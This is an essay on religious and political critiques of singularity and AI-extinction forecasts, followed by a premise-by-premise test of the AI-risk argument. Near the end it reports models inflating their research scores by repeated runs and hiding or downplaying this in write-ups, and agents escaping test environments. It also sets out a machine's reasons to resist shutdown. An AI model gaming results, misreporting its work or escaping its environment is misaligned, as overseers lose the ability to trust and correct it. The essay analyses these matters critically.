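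The philosopher John Gray made the historical comparison in an essay for The New York Review of Books. He sees Bernal as a precursor of Kurzweil, because Bernal imagined brains in cylinders exchanging thoughts directly, and a humanity that might end by "resolving itself entirely into light". Gray admits that nothing in Kurzweil's work suggests he knew the mystical traditions his ideas resemble, which makes it hard to prove that he drew on them. Gray also says that the affinities "do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments".

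Gray makes three philosophical objections to Kurzweil. Kurzweil gives evolution a purpose, though Darwin's theory has none. He identifies that purpose with progress, which is a value judgment, and he tells people that the purpose of their lives is to advance it. Gray compares Kurzweil with Spencer, as Midgley had done with Day. His essay comes closer to charges 1 and 3 than any other work discussed here. He also objects that a merged cosmic mind would lose love and courage, because these require people who are separate from one another.

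### Debunking

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that the forecast is groundless. He listed five assumptions behind the fear of a machine takeover: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that engineers will make it general-purpose like human intelligence, that human intelligence can exist in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He found no evidence for any of them, concluded that the belief was closer to religion, and called it a myth. By "myth" he meant something false or at least unsupported, whereas Midgley's myths could be true.

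Kelly calls belief in superhuman AI religious because he thinks it lacks evidence, so he doesn't commit the genetic fallacy of rejecting a claim because of its origins. The label therefore adds nothing to his case, which depends on his replies to five assumptions. Progress since 2024 has been faster than most of the forecasts that Todd scored, and general-purpose models now write software and prove theorems, so the first two assumptions look much more plausible than they did in 2017. But his reply to the last assumption has held up. Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the idea that thought alone produces progress, and pointed out that experiments take time, as trials of drugs against ageing still do.

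He also rejected the picture of minds on a ladder with humans near the top, and instead imagined species radiating outward from a common centre, each with its own mix of abilities. This is very like Midgley's radiating bush. He also denied that intelligence has a single dimension, which is half of charge 4.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), offers a better rebuttal, which doesn't rely on a comparison with religion. Kurzweil plots milestones from the first cells to the computer, and the intervals between them shrink steadily towards the present. Becker observes that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. On such a scale, the period from 100 to 10 years ago takes up as much room as the period from 1,000 to 100 years ago. People also remember recent events in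 finer detail. Someone drawing up the list in 1800 could have produced a similar line converging on 1800, even though no singularity was due then.

### Money and power

Critics who make the political argument ask who gains when people believe the prophecy. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace these schools to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the schools' ideas drive the race to build general-purpose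 AI, which concentrates power in a few companies and harms marginalised people. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, Sirius raises an obvious difficulty by asking whether many people accept the whole bundle. Plenty of effective altruists buy malaria nets and have no interest in cosmism. The movements' shared ancestry is also weak evidence of what their members believe. Gebru and Torres's claims about what companies are doing now are stronger, because readers can check them.

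Becker states his political thesis in his subtitle, which refers to "Silicon Valley's Crusade to Control the Fate of Humanity". Milan Ćirković, the astronomer who found Midgley over-sceptical, reviews the book in *The penalty of Adams* (2026) alongside Adam Kirsch's study of people who welcome a world without humans. In his subtitle, Ćirković objects to a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism.

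The artist and researcher Dejan Grba combines all three uses in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He traces AI speculation through science fiction and religion, calls some of it infantile fantasy, and argues that corporate-leaning institutes studying AI hazards help the industry spread it. He doubts that technology companies would share their privileges with everyone after a singularity, given how they behave now. His doubt seems reasonable, but it concerns who would benefit from superintelligent machines, which could arrive anyway. A financial motive is a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but the forecast may still be right, as when arms manufacturers profit from fear of a war that then happens.

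Midgley's critique also had a political side, and readers of Gebru and Torres will recognize the ruling caste of scientists she found in Bernal. But similarity is poor evidence of influence. Geraci's 2010 article, the 2019 introduction and Singler's paper don't list Midgley in their references, although all three appeared in *Zygon*, which had published her *Evolution as a Religion* in 1987. Gray's notes don't mention her either. The safe claim about Kelly, Gebru and Torres, Becker and Grba is only that their arguments resemble hers.

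### From promised heaven to predicted doom

The scientific prophets Midgley criticized were mostly optimists. Later critics extend the comparison with religion to people who expect AI to end in disaster. In this comparison, human extinction is the apocalypse, AI safety researchers are the few who can save everyone, and paradise is a future containing trillions of people, many of them digital.

The later comparison with religion fits less closely than the original joke did. In Revelation the apocalypse is certain and the faithful are saved, whereas nobody would survive extinction, and people who warn of it usually think they can prevent it. Being few doesn't make these people a priesthood any more than it does vaccine researchers, since every technical danger has specialists. The comparison with paradise also fits poorly, because a longtermist working for people a million years from now doesn't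 expect to meet them. But the critics are right that an enormous future good can make almost any present sacrifice look small.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this way of thinking much of its vocabulary. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he defined existential risk to cover both extinction and a permanent loss of potential. Charge 3, that the forecaster confuses prediction with ideal, mostly doesn't apply to what he says about extinction. He describes it as possible and recommends avoiding it, but doesn't say it is inevitable, let alone good. People can accept his advice whatever they think about posthumans.

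The charge has some force when applied to the word "potential". One of Bostrom's categories, the "crunch", covers futures in which humanity survives but can never develop into posthumanity. Grba objects that such reasoning puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a fair and sustainable society without major technological progress. Grba has a point, because Bostrom has decided what humanity ought to become as well as identified a hazard, and the word "risk" obscures that decision. Bostrom does defend his ideal elsewhere with arguments about value, as Midgley asked, but a reader who rejects it should count fewer outcomes as catastrophes than he does.

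Charge 5, that the prophecy encourages people to shelve present problems, applies again in a stronger form. Suppose a trillion people might live in the future, and a project lowers the chance of losing them all by one in a million. By this calculation, the project saves a million expected lives and ranks above a health programme that would certainly save 100,000 people today. On the same reasoning, a large enough future population will always outweigh present problems, even if nobody is lazy or hopeful.

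The calculation depends on counting possible people as equal to living ones, and on someone knowing that the reduction in risk is one in a million rather than one in a billion. At one in a billion, the result falls to a thousand lives. Many people who worry about AI don't rely on this calculation. They expect the danger within their own lifetimes, and a threat to everyone now alive is a present problem. Bostrom's 2002 list of risks included nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as badly programmed superintelligence.

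The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks the subject is a distraction. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), he described believers in the singularity and those who deny that machines could ever be intelligent as two rival churches. He called the believers' worry irresponsible, a preoccupation of rich societies that forget the real evils oppressing people and the planet. He also thought true AI utterly implausible, a claim that is much harder to defend in 2026. His complaint about priorities could still be right without that claim, since even a real danger can get too much attention.

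The usual reply is that concern for future harms need not compete with concern for present ones. A law that lets outside experts inspect a model before its release could help them find both racial bias and an ability to design weapons. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this reply in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, reading about existential threats made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Floridi as far as public concern goes. But research grants and parliamentary time are more limited than worry, and the two causes probably do compete for them to some extent.

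### The dispute of November 2026

On November 25, 2026, Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. It reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

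Amodei denied holding the view. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and that he wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

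The reported view joins "will" to "should", the pairing criticised in charge 3. Whether the employees are guilty of this depends on their reasons. If they think people should hand over power because the handover is coming anyway, they have made Day's mistake. If they think a machine would make fewer fatal errors in a particular job, others can test that claim, one job at a time. Amodei's distinction helps here, because passengers can compare accident rates, but citizens have no similar figure for deciding what their society should aim for. The political critics' point also applies to everyone involved in this episode, including Wang and Altman, who run businesses that compete with Anthropic and stand to gain if the public sees them as the ones on humanity's side.

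## Where the critique meets technical arguments about AI risk

Many people who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity rely on a four-premise argument that a reader can check step by step.

1. People can build machines much more capable than themselves.
2. A machine's level of ability does not settle what goals it has (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Training does not reliably give a machine the goals its developers intended.
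4. Many different goals would give a capable machine reasons to gain resources and resist correction.

If all four premises hold, people could build a machine that nobody can stop and that pursues something nobody wanted. The premises don't involve destiny, salvation or a law of progress, and they don't require anyone to think the outcome is good. The argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either, since sufficient skill at planning, research and persuasion would be enough.

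Critics can easily confuse technical arguments about AI risk with Kurzweil's predictions, because both camps use the word "singularity". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, separates two scenarios. In one, which Kurzweil hopes for, people merge with machines. In the other, software becomes far more capable than people and threatens their existence. Eden complains that talk of the "rapture of the nerds" makes the whole debate look illegitimate, and that critics often attack the plots of films about robot uprisings. The serious worry is that such software could harm people through indifference, as someone digging the foundations of a house kills many worms without disliking them.

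### Where the premises come from

I. J. Good set out the first part of the argument in a 1965 passage quoted in *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

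Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine gains 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. If each gain is instead half as large again as the last (10, 15, 22.5), the total grows without limit. Which of these would happen depends on whether research gets harder faster than the machines get better at it, and Good's argument doesn't settle that.

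Good at first thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Gray reports that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover. So an intelligence explosion could turn out well or badly, and much depends on the machines' goals.

Nick Bostrom supplied much of the reasoning about AI risk, which he developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. A very capable machine might aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

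Bostrom rejects the obvious objection that a really intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. He argues that even if moral truths motivate every fully rational being, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty grasps them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. Whether or not this is irrational, the man could plan brilliantly, scheduling his most painful operations for Tuesdays.

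The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't predict what developers will build. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a close reading of Bostrom's book, notes that he supposes only that a machine could have stable, overriding final goals. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

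Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final one. A machine that aims to count sand will count more if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if it places no value on its own survival. It will also count more if it keeps the same aim, so it has a reason to stop engineers changing that aim. Money, computers and energy would also help it count. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, a machine might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

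Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its bleakest recent form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case relies heavily on how AI systems are trained. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Several different goals could produce the same good scores in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would die, but the four premises show only that everyone could.

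Some of the people building these systems share the worry. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning in September 2026 about the dangers of accelerating progress. Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and for mandatory safety rules. He evidently thinks people can and should delay the next step, whereas William Day thought it was both inevitable and a duty.

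### Midgley on cleverness

Midgley anticipated part of Bostrom's point about goals in 1987, when she wrote that cleverness is useful, but that how people use it depends on their aims, and that clever people can be "just as wicked as stupid ones". She was writing about human cleverness, whereas Bostrom was writing about a machine with goals of its own. Since she counted decent aims as part of intelligence, she could also have denied that a paperclip maximizer was intelligent at all, though it would do the same damage whether or not it was called intelligent.

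On this point, Midgley and Bostrom both disagree with Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point she had criticized. In a collection of essays on the singularity edited by Uziel Awret, Tipler argues for the "inevitable goodness" of the singularity because he thinks great intellect brings good values. In *AI vs IQ*, a review of the collection, Cave says most of the contributors side with David Hume instead and treat intelligence and values as separate.

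### What a religious resemblance can show

Stephen Cave, who calls himself a keen student of mythology, begins his review by admitting that he used to be sceptical about the singularity, largely because of the "quasi-religious awe" around it. He saw in it fantasies of immortality and omnipotence that recur in every generation, and he compared the hope of mind uploading with St Paul's promise that death will be "swallowed up in victory".

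Cave still sees the resemblance, but he no longer thinks it is enough to dismiss Good's argument, because people dreamed of flying for thousands of years before they could do it. He came to agree with the philosopher David Chalmers, who published a long analysis of the argument in 2010, that there was good reason to take it seriously. Cave does not go as far as accepting it, and he adds that a reader can take it seriously and still reject its premises or its conclusion.

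Rejecting Good's argument because of its religious echoes would be the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but that origin is no evidence against the structure. Midgley's own definition of myth also rules out this inference, because if a story's symbolic power is independent of its truth, its power can't show whether it is true. This also limits what Cave can conclude from his example, since people dreamed of perpetual motion for centuries and never achieved it.

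The critics can fairly reply that people's reasons for believing something matter a great deal when their belief is the main evidence for it. Suppose experts would announce a danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. Their announcement then multiplies the odds of the danger by nine. But suppose the story is so gripping, or so profitable, that they would announce it 80 percent of the time even if there were no danger. Then the announcement multiplies the odds by only nine eighths, so it provides almost no evidence of the danger, though it doesn't make the danger any less likely.

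A resemblance to religion therefore justifies closer scrutiny where evidence is thin and believers gain from believing. Midgley suspected such gains when she traced Day's confidence to a wish and wondered whether other scientists put inflated claims in their last chapters to sell books. AI companies gain when investors think their products are about to transform the world, and people who write alarming books benefit from sales. A wish is harder to find behind a forecast of extinction, though forecasters may enjoy being among the few who understand the danger.

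John Gray had criticized Kurzweil for giving evolution a purpose, but when he reviewed James Barrat's book on AI and human extinction in 2023, he judged Barrat's reasons for alarm to be rigorously empirical. One was that the designers of ChatGPT did not understand how its capabilities had developed. Gray still called the echoes of religion "unmistakable" and admitted that it was tempting to treat Kurzweil's hopes and Barrat's fears as rival apocalyptic myths. He also kept part of his old criticism, calling the idea that evolution tends towards a single godlike intelligence a relic of monotheism. He thought the outcome might be more like Homer's warring gods. The four premises don't require a single machine, so that objection doesn't apply to them.

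Dismissals of the singularity need scrutiny too. In 2015 the philosopher Alva Noë called it a fantasy in NHPR's *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*, partly because nobody had yet made anything as intelligent as an amoeba. That comparison is very hard to maintain for systems that prove theorems, unless "intelligent" means something largely unrelated to what a system can do.

Noë also argued that if machines can't have values, engineers are only making safe appliances, and if they can, the machines are persons and installing our values in them is slavery. In the first case, engineers still have to make the appliances safe, which matters if one can break into a power grid. The second case raises a real question about how people should treat such machines, but it doesn't make the machines harmless. Noë himself ended by asking whether the weak could persuade the strong.

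### Can the lesser design the greater?

Midgley made one argument that, if it worked, would refute the premise that people can build machines more capable than themselves. She said the idea of the lesser designing the greater "seems incoherent", and asked whether a child could invent an adult, a fool a genius, or a crook an honest person.

People can build systems that are more capable than they are. The engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't have beaten Kasparov. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, and the people who built the systems had not known the answers. They only had to design a training process and a way of scoring the results, and it is often much easier to recognize a good answer than to find one. Natural selection, which Midgley accepted, led from bacteria to Einstein without a designer.

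Her argument regains some force when answers are hard to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have established ways to find such an error, but a fool who asks a genius how to run a country has no comparable way to check the advice, and might well prefer the advice of a confident fraud.

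Midgley said that each of us projects our faults into our work, and that the more ambitious the work, the more glaring the faults become. She thought we know just what faults to expect in a superman designed by an earlier century, and she saw no reason to think our own century would do better. Read as a warning, this comes close to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Bostrom makes a related point. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine with the goal of making paperclips than one with human-like values, and he warns that his thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a machine whatever goal people choose.

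Midgley feared that the superman's makers would build their own bad ideals into him. Alignment researchers also fear a machine with goals that nobody chose. Solving that problem would not resolve Midgley's worry, because even if a machine did exactly what its makers wanted, they might want a super-Napoleon rather than a super-Buddha.

### The railway test, premise by premise

Midgley's railway test is whether the early stages of a project work and whether outsiders can inspect them. Machines that beat people at some very hard tasks already exist, and outsiders can inspect their proofs and games. The part of the premise about capability that remains open is whether machines will become much better than people at nearly everything. Kevin Kelly's objection to limitless intelligence doesn't settle this, since a machine could be far more capable than people and still have limits. The fastest proposed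 route is Good's, in which machines improve machines, and there is now some evidence about its early stages.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examines how much the company's agents speed up its own research. From March to October, the share of assigned research tasks that the agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from work on a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but that AI helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

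METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

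*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, an entire research project. Each had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its basic training, using 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Their techniques were compared with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. On a generous count, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. The figure fell to 15 percent once Owen and Bye allowed for the slower training Sol's technique required and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

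Newer models also fell short of the paper, even though their training data probably included it, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them. But this was only one demanding project, and many human teams would also fail to match a successful published paper with a fixed budget and no colleagues to ask.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports changes of pace in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, but no clear change in the public records for seven problems in algorithmic efficiency, including chess software and the training of small models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that benchmarks favour narrow tasks with answers that are easy to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities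 are getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to apply a test that depends on inspection. Machines that help people do AI research have passed Midgley's test, but machines that do it entirely by themselves have not, and an intelligence explosion remains an extrapolation.

The orthogonality thesis is harder to test with a working model, because it is a claim about what could exist. Clever, wicked people are some evidence for it, though people differ much less from one another than machines might. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't determine what the next system will try to do, because that depends on training, and developers don't pick goals at random.

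In Owen and Bye's experiment, which also bears on training, the two models repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so a useless method can look good if someone repeats it often enough and keeps the best result. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would falsely inflate their scores and did it anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Both also presented existing methods as largely new.

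Epoch AI had asked for a better technique, but the models only made the score look better. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Owen and Bye leave open whether it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show that either model had a lasting goal of its own. But it is good evidence that two leading developers had not managed to train out a plainly unwanted habit. Human researchers have the same habit, as Midgley's remark about projecting our faults would suggest, though the models may have acquired it from training that rewarded high scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems.

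The premise that many goals would give a machine reasons to gain resources and resist correction has the least direct support. Bostrom's reasoning works well for a machine pursuing a fixed aim over years. It applies much less clearly to current models, which mostly work on tasks lasting hours or days and may not carry any aim from one task to the next. The prediction of catastrophe is also an extrapolation, and nobody should want even an early example to confirm it.

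If each of the four premises has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. The even chances are guesses, so the result is too, but 6 percent is a lot when everyone could die.

The railway test applies to reassurances too. People could ask whether a train's brakes worked without waiting for a crash. Developers who say they will be able to control far more capable systems are asking for trust, so they should have to show control at the earlier stages and let outsiders inspect it. At the stage Epoch AI tested, the researchers had to check each result themselves because they couldn't take the models' reports at face value.
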